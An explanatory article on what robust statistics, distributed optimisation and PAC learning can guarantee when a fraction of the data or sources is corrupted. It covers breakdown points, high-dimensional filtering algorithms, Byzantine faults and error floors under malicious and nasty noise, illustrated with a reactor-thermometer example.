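# What learning and optimisation methods can guarantee when their inputs may be corrupted

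## What does a guarantee against corrupted inputs say?

Robust learning and optimisation is a field of statistics, computer science and control engineering that studies how to compute good answers from data that may be partly wrong or deliberately false. Its main results are theorems that bound how far a computed answer can be from the right one, as long as the corrupted part of the data stays within a stated limit. The statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber began this work in the 1960s, engineers of fault-tolerant computers took up a related problem around 1980, and machine learning now draws on both.

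Suppose a chemical reactor has four thermometers, and a controller opens or closes a cooling valve according to the temperature. Three thermometers work and read 79, 80 and 81 degrees. The fourth reads 20, because it has broken or somebody has tampered with it. The controller needs a single number, x, and a common way to get one is optimisation. This means defining a loss, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the data, and searching for the candidate with the smallest loss. If the loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and the four readings, it is smallest at their mean, 65 degrees. The controller might then close the cooling valve even though the reactor is at 80 degrees.

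The search usually follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with x. At x = 80, the three working thermometers contribute 2, 0 and −2 to the gradient, which cancel out, and the fourth contributes 120, so the next step goes towards 20. Training a large model works the same way, with many numbers in place of x, and one false contribution can outweigh the others there too.

Each thermometer is a source, meaning a supplier of information. The adversary is whoever or whatever produces the false values. A source is honest if the adversary has not altered it, even if its readings are noisy. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) points out that an adversary who controls a single data point can move the mean as far as they like. The median of the four readings above is 79.5.

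### The four parts of a guarantee

Calling the median "robust" is vague unless we specify what the adversary may alter, how much of it, what the honest inputs are like, and how large an error remains. The limit on how much the adversary may alter is called the corruption budget. It is usually given as a number f out of n sources or as a fraction of the data points.

Three theorems show how much the parts can vary. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) takes an interval of possible values from each source instead of a single number. Its rule returns everything between the smallest and the largest value that lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Suppose at most one of the four thermometers is false and the others are accurate to within 2 degrees. Their readings give the intervals 77–81, 78–82, 79–83 and 18–22, and the rule returns 79–81. Kamath gives the standard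 result for the median of a sample from a normal distribution. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) treats a more general problem, in which each source has its own loss function and the aim is to minimise the total loss of the honest sources.

| | Intervals (Marzullo) | Median (Kamath) | Joint optimisation (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
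| What the adversary may alter | The whole interval that a source reports | Any data points, after inspecting the sample | Everything that a source sends to a trusted server |
| Corruption budget | f of n sources, with f below n/3 | A fraction η of the points, below 1/3 | f of n sources, with f below n/2 |
| Honest inputs | Every honest interval contains the true value | Independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 | The best answer for any n − f sources lies within ε of the best answer for any n − 2f of them |
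| Remaining error | The result contains the true value and is no wider than some honest interval | At most of the order of 1/√n + η, with probability of at least 95% | Within 2ε of the best answer for any n − f honest sources |

Every theorem of this kind needs an assumption about the honest inputs. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show why with a family of distributions in which exactly one value has positive probability, ε, and that value is the mean. On clean data, one can find the mean by sampling until some value appears twice. But an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the data can remove every copy of that value, leaving no information about the mean.

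The bottom row of the table mixes two kinds of assurance. Marzullo's theorem is a pure worst-case guarantee, which holds for every corruption within the budget and involves no probability. The theorem on the median also covers every corruption within the budget, but up to one honest sample in twenty may be so unrepresentative that the bound fails. If a controller drew a fresh sample every minute, that would allow an average of 72 failures a day. More data reduces this risk. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane state, the required sample size grows only logarithmically as the permitted failure rate falls, so going from one failure in twenty to one in a million takes about 4.6 times as much data.

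Success in tests is weaker evidence than either. A test measures the damage from one attack, and an attack that nobody has tried may do more. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. In experiments on joint training, models consistently did worse on new data when some participants could send arbitrary messages than when those participants could only falsify their own training data. The experiments could not settle whether falsified data is less dangerous or whether researchers had tried poor attacks with it. A proof showed that the difference is real, at least for convex losses (those with no separate valleys in which a search can get stuck). But proofs hold only as far as their assumptions about the honest inputs do, and tests on real data are one way to find out whether those assumptions fail.

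### Corruption models

Random error is the mildest form of corruption. Even a working thermometer has some. Nobody chooses it, and averaging n independent readings shrinks it in proportion to 1/√n.

Huber contamination is named after Peter Huber, who described it in 1964. In the definition Hopkins and Li (2019) give in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, every data point comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN, where D is the honest distribution, N can be any distribution, and ε is the fixed probability that a point comes from N. The adversary chooses N and may know D, but cannot see the sample, remove honest points, or coordinate false points with one another. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also describes a somewhat stronger "oblivious" adversary, who must likewise commit before seeing the sample but can coordinate the false points.

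In adversarial replacement, which statisticians call strong contamination, n honest points are drawn before the adversary acts. The adversary then inspects them, removes up to εn of them and puts anything in their place. The power to remove points matters because someone who replaces the hottest tenth of the readings with ordinary ones lowers the average without inserting any implausible values.

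Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that for any type of corruption, an adversary who sees the sample first has no advantage in principle over one who commits in advance, if the learner can collect polynomially more data. The learner gathers a much larger sample and runs the original method on a random part of it, so the adversary cannot know which points will be used. Keeping a dataset secret therefore adds little protection that extra data could not supply. However, their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a method that needs 1,000 points against an adversary who commits in advance might need of the order of a trillion against one who sees the sample first. Some increase is unavoidable for at least one standard problem, testing the mean of a normal distribution, where the requirement is known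 to rise from n to roughly n^(4/3).

Data poisoning is harder to place in this order, because the term describes where the corruption enters and its use varies. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) applies it to an adversary who inspects the sample and then adds chosen points, and proves that this model is equivalent to Huber's. Boudou and colleagues, who study joint training, use the term for a participant who follows the training procedure faithfully on an entirely false local dataset. In both cases the adversary can corrupt training data but cannot otherwise interfere with training.

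A Byzantine source is under no such restriction. It may send anything at any time, change tactics halfway through, see the other messages and collude with other Byzantine sources. A poisoned participant still sends a gradient that comes from some dataset, so the shape of the loss limits what that gradient can be. Boudou and colleagues compared the two by how far the trained model's loss can shift when a single honest training example changes. If f of the n participants are poisoned, the extra shift is of the order of f/(n − f), which stays below 1 as long as f is less than n/2. If they are Byzantine, and the aggregation rule is optimal in other respects, the extra shift is at least of the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once f reaches n/3, and this bound grows without limit as f approaches n/2.

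The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described computer components as generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Their definition concerns only what a component does, so it covers accidental faults as well as sabotage. For example, a faulty unit can unintentionally send different messages to different processors by putting a marginal signal on a line, which some read as 0 and others as 1.

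This has happened in practice. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* records that a technician once fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data line in a space shuttle laboratory, and the resulting interference split the four computers on the line two against two. On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for a shuttle mission, one of four computers disagreed with the rest, and three seconds later a second disagreed with the remaining two. The countdown had to stop, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other as well. All four computers were working correctly. A cracked diode in a unit that fed them data had shortened some of the pulses, and the receivers differed slightly in how short a pulse they could detect.

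Accidents and attacks call for different arguments about the budget. Marzullo's method relies on sensors that fail independently, so two failures at once are much rarer than one. An attacker who has reached one thermometer may well reach the next by the same route, so a budget of one that is more than enough for wear and tear may be far too small for sabotage.

### The two-scenario argument

Suppose that two of the four thermometers read 20 and the other two read 80, and that up to two may be false. The reactor could be at 20 degrees, with the adversary controlling the pair that reads 80, or at 80 degrees, with the adversary controlling the pair that reads 20. The controller receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule returns the same answer. An answer of 20 or 80 could be 60 degrees off. An answer of 50 is 30 degrees off in both cases, and no other answer has a smaller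 worst-case error.

The same argument works for readings other than 80. If the second pair reads 20 + D, every rule is wrong by at least D/2 in one of the scenarios, and the adversary can make D as large as they like. Randomising the rule does not avoid the problem. No answer is less than D/2 away from both temperatures, so in at least one scenario a randomised rule is wrong by D/2 or more at least half the time.

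Liu and colleagues prove the general statement in the same way. Take one honest source whose loss is smallest at some point, and a Byzantine source that reports the same loss function shifted by slightly more than 2ε. No answer can be within ε of both minima, and the server cannot tell which source is honest, so once f reaches n/2, no deterministic method can guarantee any finite error. Below one half, the two scenarios are no longer equally possible. If three thermometers read 80 and one reads 20, and at most one can be false, then 20 cannot be correct, because that would require three false thermometers. When fewer than half the sources are corrupted, the median of single-number readings always lies between the lowest and the highest honest value. A method's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corruption that can make its error arbitrarily large, and for many methods it is well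 below one half.

Some error remains even when less than half the data is corrupted. Diakonikolas and Kane apply the argument to two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε. An adversary can add a fraction ε of false points to each so that the resulting mixtures are identical. Even unlimited data would determine only the mixture, so an error of order ε remains.

The limit is also stricter when there is no trusted computer to collect the messages. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander and two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander or the second lieutenant is lying. In general, agreement in this setting requires more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because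 the second lieutenant can no longer invent an order.

Signatures work by making one of the scenarios impossible, and other kinds of knowledge do the same:

- A physical model can rule out a reading. If the reactor was certainly at 78 degrees a minute ago and cannot change by more than 5 degrees a minute, it is not at 20 now. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) gives a method for systems with a known linear model that always returns a set containing the true state, even when the attacker controls all but one sensor. The catch is size, since it is hard to keep the set small once more than half of the sensors are false. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) recovers the exact state in such cases, but only under further conditions on the system.

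- Trusted data can decide between the candidates. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, let the method return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. In the reactor the list would be 20 and 80, and one reading from a thermometer known to be sound would settle the matter. In general, a list of m candidates needs a number of verified data points of the order of log m. The final answer can be no better than the best entry on the list, and according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) earlier methods produced only rather inaccurate lists.

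- A protected sensor, one that the adversary cannot reach, removes every scenario in which that sensor is false. Faults that announce themselves are just as useful: Marzullo notes that if every failure is detectable, a single working sensor out of n is enough.

A weaker adversary can have the same effect as better knowledge. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) concerns fitting a linear formula to data when the errors in the measured outcomes are chosen independently of the inputs. The estimate then converges to the truth even if most of the outcomes are false. The limit of one half therefore applies to an adversary who can construct a complete alternative version of the data.

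### Safety-critical applications

An application is safety-critical when a wrong output can kill or injure people or cause major damage. Its specification typically includes conditions that must hold at every moment, which Marzullo calls safety conditions. His example is a relief valve that must be open whenever the pressure in a vessel exceeds a ceiling. Good average performance does not show that such a condition always holds. A controller that is right in 9,999 minutes out of 10,000 still fails about once a week, and a single failure can cause an explosion. An average also weights each situation by how often it occurs, but an attacker can choose the situation. Designers often save money by assuming that faults are mild, for instance that a faulty computer may stop responding but will never give a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues concluded that designers cannot save money this way when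 they need extremely high reliability.

The controller must then choose a safe action despite the remaining error. Suppose that the cooling valve must be open above 81.5 degrees, and that the false thermometer now reports 83 instead of 20. Its interval becomes 81–85, and Marzullo's rule returns 79–82. The three correct intervals alone would have put the temperature at no more than 81, but the controller cannot identify them. Because part of the result lies above 81.5, the valve should open. Marzullo accepts such unnecessary openings of the relief valve in order to avoid an explosion. For a catalyst that may enter the vessel only above a minimum pressure, the controller should inject it only if every value in the pressure interval is high enough. If the intervals are very wide, the valve will hardly ever close and the catalyst will hardly ever go in, so the plant will be safe but of little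 use.

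## What do robust statistics promise, and what does high dimension cost?

The median of the thermometer readings is a robust estimator: a few false inputs cannot move it far. Classical robust statistics has ways to measure how robust such a rule is, and for single numbers the results are good. But many modern datasets record thousands of quantities for each patient, image or transaction, and on these the classical rules either lose accuracy or become impossible to compute. Methods found since 2016 avoid both problems, at least when the uncorrupted data follow a simple model.

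### Influence and breakdown

In 1964 Huber proposed a compromise between the mean and the median. For readings near the candidate answer, his loss is the squared distance, as for the mean. For readings further away, it grows only in proportion to the distance, as for the median, so each of these readings contributes the same amount to the gradient however far away it is. If the loss changes form at a distance of 2 degrees, Huber's estimate for the earlier thermometer readings of 79, 80, 81 and 20 degrees is 79.3 degrees, and it would still be 79.3 if the broken thermometer read −1,000.

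The statistician Frank Hampel, in his thesis of 1968, introduced two measures that are still standard, the influence function and the breakdown point. The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of corruption. Suppose that a fraction t of the data takes the value x and the rest follows the honest distribution F. The influence of x is the distance that the estimate T moves, divided by t, as t shrinks to zero:

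IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here δₓ is the distribution in which every value equals x. The influence of x on the mean is x − μ, where μ is the true mean, so it has no upper limit. The influence of x on the median of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is 1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below it.

Robust estimates can be less accurate than the mean when no data are corrupted. The variance of an estimate from n points is roughly the average squared influence divided by n. For standard normal data, that average is 1 for the mean and 1.57 for the median, so the median needs 57% more data for the same accuracy. Huber's estimate needs only about 5% more if its loss switches from quadratic to linear at 1.345 standard deviations.

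The breakdown point measures resistance to large amounts of corruption. It is the smallest fraction of false points that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) puts it at 1/(N + 1) for the mean, the worst possible value, since adding one false point to N genuine ones is enough. For the median it is one half, because an adversary who controls half the points can place them all far to one side and move the median there too.

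Between these extremes, one can calculate the median's error exactly. Suppose the honest points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and 10% of the data are false points at plus infinity. Half of all the data lie below the median, and all of those points are honest. Since honest points make up 90% of the data, 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of them lie below the median, which puts it 0.14 standard deviations above the centre of their distribution. The influence function predicts almost the same error, 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125, but it is much less accurate for heavier corruption. With 49% false points, it predicts an error of 0.61, while the true error is 2.06.

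More data shrinks the median's random error, to about 0.001 with a million points, but does not remove the shift of 0.14. An adversary who can replace chosen points does more damage by moving the lowest tenth of the sample to the top. The new median then lies above 60% of the original points, an error of 0.25. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) prove in *When does the Tukey Median work?* that no attack on the median causes an error above 0.14 under Huber contamination, or above 0.25 if the adversary can also remove honest points.

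The error is permanent because the adversary can choose the false values freely. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies a weaker adversary, who can choose the centre of each false point but must leave it with the same normal noise as the uncorrupted points. The error can then fall to zero as the amount of data grows.

The ceiling of one half for the breakdown point applies only to rules that move with the data, so that adding 5 degrees to every reading adds 5 degrees to the answer. A rule that always answers "80 degrees" has a breakdown point of 1, because no data can change its answer. Even for rules that move with the data, *Breakdown and groups* describes the success of the concept as more fragile than people generally suppose. If a small group of points lies almost exactly on a straight line, it may be possible to find them even when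 99% of the data is noise. This works because ordinary noise does not form a second line, though an adversary could construct one.

### From one coordinate to ten thousand

Suppose each data point has d = 10,000 coordinates, such as the activity of 10,000 genes in one patient. The uncorrupted points come from a normal distribution whose coordinates are independent and have standard deviation 1, and the task is to estimate all 10,000 means. The usual measure of error is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the coordinates.

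The simplest generalisation of the median takes the median of each coordinate separately. An adversary with 10% of the data can give every false point an enormous value in every coordinate. This shifts each median by 0.14, so in d = 10,000 dimensions the total error is √(10,000 × 0.14²) = 14. Without corruption, the mean of n = 1,000,000 points would be off by about √(d/n) = 0.1.

Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error of this rule can be of order ε√d when a fraction ε of the data is corrupted. Kamath gives a lower bound of the same order for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. According to *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022), both rules have a breakdown point of one half. An estimator can therefore have the best possible breakdown point and still be very inaccurate.

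Discarding suspicious points one at a time does not solve the problem either. In d = 10,000 dimensions, almost every honest point is about √d = 100 away from the true mean, because 10,000 small deviations add up. False points at that distance therefore look ordinary. But if they make up 10% of the data and all lie in the same direction, they move the sample mean by 10.

The Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, avoids the growth in error with dimension by using every direction at once. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through the point leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth.

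To see why this works, suppose again that 10% of the data is false and the sample is very large. Any cut through the true mean has half of the honest points on each side, which is 45% of all the data, so the true mean has a depth of at least 0.45. The Tukey median is at least as deep. A cut through the Tukey median, at right angles to the line joining it to the true mean, therefore has at least 45% of the data on the side away from the true mean. At most 10% of the data is false, so honest points on that side make up at least 35% of the data. That is 39% of the honest points, so if they follow a normal distribution, the estimate is at most 0.28 standard deviations from the centre. This argument does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the adversary can also remove honest points, the formula that Zhu and colleagues prove gives a bound of 0.52.

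This accuracy comes with a lower breakdown point. For symmetric distributions, Zhu and colleagues put it at one third under Huber contamination in two or more dimensions, and at one quarter in three or more dimensions if the adversary can also remove points. In their example, the uncorrupted data are split equally among the four corners of a square in three-dimensional space. The adversary moves the points at one corner off the square's plane, so the four groups form a triangular pyramid. Every point inside the pyramid then has a depth of one quarter and counts as a Tukey median, so the adversary can move the median as far as they like by raising the tip.

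The greater obstacle is computation. Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard. No known method can do it in time polynomial in the number of dimensions, d, in the worst case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method with the same order of error as the Tukey median that estimates the mean along a grid of directions, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with d. For d = 10,000, even 2^d has 3,011 digits. Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust methods of the time seemed unusable even for regression on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

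### The filtering algorithm

In 2016 two groups published polynomial-time methods, whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the data. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grows only with √(log d). Diakonikolas, Kamath and four colleagues removed the dependence on dimension, apart from the √(d/n) error that is unavoidable even with clean data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) presented simpler versions intended to answer Huber's complaint.

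These methods do not try to identify every false point. False points in random directions largely cancel out and do little harm to the mean. To move the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of false points must on average lie δ/ε away in that direction, and this adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example with false points at distance 100, the variance along their common direction rises from 1 to about 900. The filter looks for such directions:

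1. Discard the points that are much further than √d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points. The matrix gives their variance along every direction, and a standard calculation (finding its top eigenvector) yields the direction in which the variance is greatest.
3. If that variance exceeds 1 by no more than the order of ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
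4. Otherwise, project all points onto that direction. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution allows, remove the points beyond it, and return to step 2.

In a less obvious attack, the false tenth of the data lies only 3 standard deviations out in one direction and looks honest in all others. A false point is then about 100.04 from the true mean, compared with about 100 for an honest point, so distance cannot distinguish them. But the variance along that direction is 1.71 instead of 1. Discarding every point beyond a cutoff just under 3 in that direction removes all the false points and only about one honest point in 700.

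A cut usually removes some honest points as well. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the threshold can be set so that at least two-thirds of the removed points are false, if ε is small enough and the honest points are representative of a normal distribution.

The stopping rule works because false points cannot move the mean far while the covariance stays small. Suppose the variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction. Along the line between the average honest point and the average false point, the honest points already contribute a variance of about 1, so the distance between the two averages can add only about λ to the variance. That distance is therefore at most of order √(λ/ε). Since the false points are a fraction ε of the data, they shift the mean by at most about √(ελ).

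The full bound is of order δ + √(ελ), where δ is the most that deleting a fraction ε of the honest points can change their mean. For a normal distribution, deleting the lowest tenth raises the mean by 0.195 standard deviations. The proof requires the honest sample to be stable, meaning that neither its mean nor its variance changes much in any direction after any such deletion. Large normal samples are stable with high probability, but nobody can check this for a particular dataset without knowing which points are honest.

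If the honest distribution is not normal and we know only a bound on its variance, step 4 has no known tail to compare the data with. A randomised filter then removes each point with probability proportional to its squared distance along the suspicious direction, so that on average it removes at least as many false points as honest ones. The simplest proof guarantees only a two-in-three chance of success. Deciding independently whether to remove each point makes the chance of failure exponentially small in the number of false points, so this version is better for a safety-critical system.

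Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, analyse a version that downweights suspicious points instead of removing them. Each step requires one direction of greatest variance, and the method can be run without knowing how heavy the tails of the honest data are. The total weight removed must slightly exceed the corrupted fraction. Their proof works as long as this weight is below one third, and their experiments showed the same threshold.

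### Error rates and sample sizes

If the honest data are normally distributed with known covariance and an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the points, the filter's error is on the order of ε√(log(1/ε)) once the sample is large enough. Diakonikolas and Kane put the required sample size on the order of d/ε², where d is the dimension. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000-dimensional data would require about a million points at 10% corruption and 100 million at 1%.

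If the covariance is unknown but the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of the order of σ√ε. No method can do better under that assumption. For example, a distribution with variance 1 can have 1% of its points 10 standard deviations from the mean on one side, and an adversary who removes them shifts the mean by about 0.1, which is √0.01. Because the target is less precise, the required sample is only of the order of d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, or about a million points for 1% corruption.

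Most theorems on filtering hold only when ε is below some small, unspecified constant. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) covers every ε below one half with a different method, which solves a large optimisation problem over polynomials. At 49% corruption, its bound is about 5σ, compared with 35σ for the best earlier filter, ignoring constant factors. The data also become less informative near one half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) shows that N points of which k are false give at most as much information as N − 2k clean ones, so at 49% corruption a million points give at most as much as 20,000 clean ones.

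The table lists the main guarantees, with errors given as orders of magnitude for large samples. Each bound holds with high probability over the draw of the honest points. All the methods except the Tukey median run in polynomial time.

| Method | Adversary | Corruption budget | Honest points | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey median (Kamath) | Adversarial replacement | Below 1/4 | Normal, known covariance | ε |
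| Filter (Diakonikolas and Kane) | Adversarial replacement | Below a small constant | Normal, known covariance | ε√(log(1/ε)) |
| Refined filter (Diakonikolas and Kane) | Huber contamination | Below a small constant | Normal, known covariance | ε |
| Randomised filter (Diakonikolas and Kane) | Adversarial replacement | Below a small constant | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε |
| Polynomial optimisation (Chen and colleagues) | Adversarial replacement | Below 1/2 | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) |

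### What efficient algorithms can reach

The first two rows of the table differ by a factor of √(log(1/ε)). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap. Their theorem concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages of chosen functions over the data distribution instead of individual data points. Filtering and most other known methods for these problems can work this way. To reach an error of order ε, such an algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in some power of d, or answers so precise that the number of samples needed to obtain them grows faster than any fixed power of d and 1/ε.

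The hard cases in the proof hide the corruption in one unknown direction, and the data are exactly normal in all the others. Along the hidden direction, the adversary arranges the points so that their mean, variance and several higher moments (averages of higher powers) match those of a normal distribution centred elsewhere. The covariance therefore doesn't reveal the direction. In 10,000 dimensions, checking just the fourth moments would mean computing about 10^16 quantities.

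The theorem assumes that the adversary can remove honest points as well as add false ones. The adversary can remove the most extreme honest points in some direction, which lowers the variance there by the order of ε log(1/ε). It can then add false points on one side, which restores the variance but shifts the mean by the order of ε√(log(1/ε)). Under Huber contamination the adversary cannot remove points, and the refined filter in the table achieves error of order ε in polynomial time. The gap is modest in practice, since the extra factor of √(log(1/ε)) is 2.1 at 1% corruption and 3.7 at one in a million.

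The gap between exponential-time and efficient methods can be larger if the covariance of the honest data is unknown. If the average p-th power of the distance from the mean is bounded in every direction, for some p above 2, an exponential-time method can reach an error of order ε^(1 − 1/p). For p = 4 and one false point in 10,000, that is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the efficient methods with error √ε.

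Counting queries cannot explain this gap, because a statistical-query algorithm can solve the problem with few queries by spending exponential time processing the answers. Hopkins and Li instead relate the problem to small-set expansion, the task of finding a small group of nodes in a network with unusually few links to the rest. They show that substantially improving the existing approaches would give an efficient algorithm for that task, which many researchers think does not exist. This does not prove that every approach must fail.

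About d points are enough in principle to estimate the covariance itself from corrupted normal data to within 10% in every direction, but efficient methods seem to need about d² when ε is a constant. In the running example, that is 100 million points instead of 10,000. In *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) reduce the number for efficient methods to about ε²d² + d, up to small powers of d, under adversarial replacement. That is about a million points at 10% corruption, and at 1% the gap almost disappears. Their lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms suggest that little further improvement is possible.

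### An unknown corruption budget

Every bound so far contains ε, which is rarely known in practice. For normal data under Huber contamination, some polynomial-time methods reach the optimal error without being given ε. But it is much harder to state how large the error may be when ε is unknown.

In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study regions that must contain the true mean with a set probability, whatever the corrupted fraction ε is, up to 5%. They prove that with n points in d dimensions, the smallest such region has a width of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). Even if all the data are clean, halving the width means raising the number of points per dimension to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The region must be this wide because clean data from one normal distribution can look like corrupted data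 from another. Narrow regions are also hard to compute. To reach a width of 1/√m, a statistical-query algorithm needs time that grows roughly like d to a power proportional to m. The alternative is to fix a corruption budget in advance and quote the error for that budget, which is valid only if the corrupted fraction stays within it.

### Honest differences and the use of an estimate

All these theorems assume that the honest points come from a single distribution. In the earlier example, the tenth of the data that lay 3 standard deviations from the rest could be false, or it could come from an honest hospital that treats older people. The filter removes these points in both cases, because the data are the same. If the hospital is honest, the estimate is wrong by 0.3 standard deviations for the whole patient population, even without an adversary. The stopping rule does not detect this error,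 because the variance of the remaining points is normal. The filter can also remove rare but genuine readings that precede an accident.

The theorems also bound only the distance between the estimate and the true mean. The harm from an error depends on the decision made using the estimate. If the reactor's cooling valve must open above 81.5 degrees, an estimate that is half a degree too low is harmless when the true temperature is 70 degrees, but leaves the valve shut when it is 81.7. With 10,000 coordinates, a small total error may fall entirely on the one coordinate that determines the decision, and an adversary who knows how the estimate will be used can aim for that coordinate.

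## What can be learned from a single dataset that is partly corrupted?

People often collect data to learn a rule they can apply to new cases. For example, the operator of a chemical plant may train a model on records of past reactor states to label new states as safe or dangerous. If some of those records are false, the operator needs to know how often the model can be wrong about new states.

For clean data, the usual criterion of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and chooses a model from a fixed class. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) defines the class as learnable if, for every positive ε and δ, enough examples ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that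 the chosen model's average loss on new data is at most ε above that of the best model in the class. This difference in average loss is called the model's excess risk. If the loss counts mistakes and one model in the class is always right, the excess risk is the error rate.

A class of classifiers is learnable in this sense if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that divide d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, it is d + 1.

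### Error floors

Corruption puts a lower limit on the error rate. From here on, α is the corrupted fraction, because learning theory uses ε for accuracy.

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. In this model, an adversary controls each example with independent probability α and may replace the examples it controls with anything. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that the learner cannot guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α). Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz studied nasty noise in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999). This is the adversarial replacement described earlier, except that the number of replaced examples varies randomly around αn. Here the lower limit on the error rate is 2α. At 5% corruption, the two limits are 5.3% and 10%.

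An example with two rules shows where both numbers come from. Suppose the rules agree on every state of the reactor except the one in which a certain pump is off. Rule A labels that state safe and rule B labels it dangerous. In the training data, the pump is off in 10% of the examples, and half of these are labelled safe and half dangerous. The other 90% fit both rules.

With nasty noise, the pump may really be off 10% of the time. If rule A is true, the examples with the pump off were all originally labelled "safe", and the adversary relabelled half of them, which is 5% of the dataset. If rule B is true, the adversary did the reverse. The data are the same in both cases, so a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same state misclassifies states with the pump off in one of them, and those are 10% of new states.

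A malicious adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt, so 95% of the honest examples with the pump off survive. The adversary can match their number only if the pump is off less often. If the pump is really off 5.26% of the time, the surviving honest examples make up 5% of the dataset, and the adversary can use the 5% it controls to show the pump off with the opposite label. The error is then 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%.

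More data would only measure the shares of 5%, 5% and 90% more precisely, and these are the same under both rules, so unlimited computing power would not help either. If 5% of the labels were instead wrong at random, about 95% of the examples with the pump off would be labelled correctly, and a majority vote among them would soon identify the correct label. Konstantinov and colleagues show that knowing which source supplied each example can also remove the floor on the error.

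With unlimited computing time, a learner can get arbitrarily close to both floors by trying every model in the class and keeping the one that contradicts the fewest examples. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this gives 2α for nasty noise. The true rule contradicts at most a fraction α of the received examples, so the best-fitting model does too. But the examples that model contradicts may all be honest, and it may also be wrong about every honest example the adversary removed, which adds up to another α.

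The limits are much stricter for a learner that sees only one kind of example. This matters for safety because a plant may have years of records of normal operation and hardly any of accidents. Suppose there are 101 unusual states, of which one is dangerous and the other 100 are harmless, each making up 0.1% of normal operation. An adversary who controls about 0.1% of the records can insert the dangerous state as often as each harmless one occurs, so that all 101 look alike. A model that accepts them all misses every dangerous case, and one that rejects them all raises a false alarm in 10% of normal operation. Kearns and Li prove more generally that the tolerable corruption rate falls in proportion as the number of such states grows.

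### Randomised classifiers and clean inputs

These floors apply to fixed classifiers. A classifier that instead tosses a coin whenever the pump is off is wrong half the time in that state, whichever rule is true. Its overall error is 5% in the example with nasty noise and 2.6% in the one with malicious noise. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomisation halves the floor for malicious noise in general, answering a question open since 1999.

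For nasty noise the gain is smaller. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had shown how to convert a method with error τ under malicious noise into one with error about τ(1 − α) + α under nasty noise, as long as the method works for every distribution of inputs. With τ = 2.6% and α = 5%, the error is about 7.5%, or 1.5α. Blanc then proved that no method can do better without knowing the distribution of inputs.

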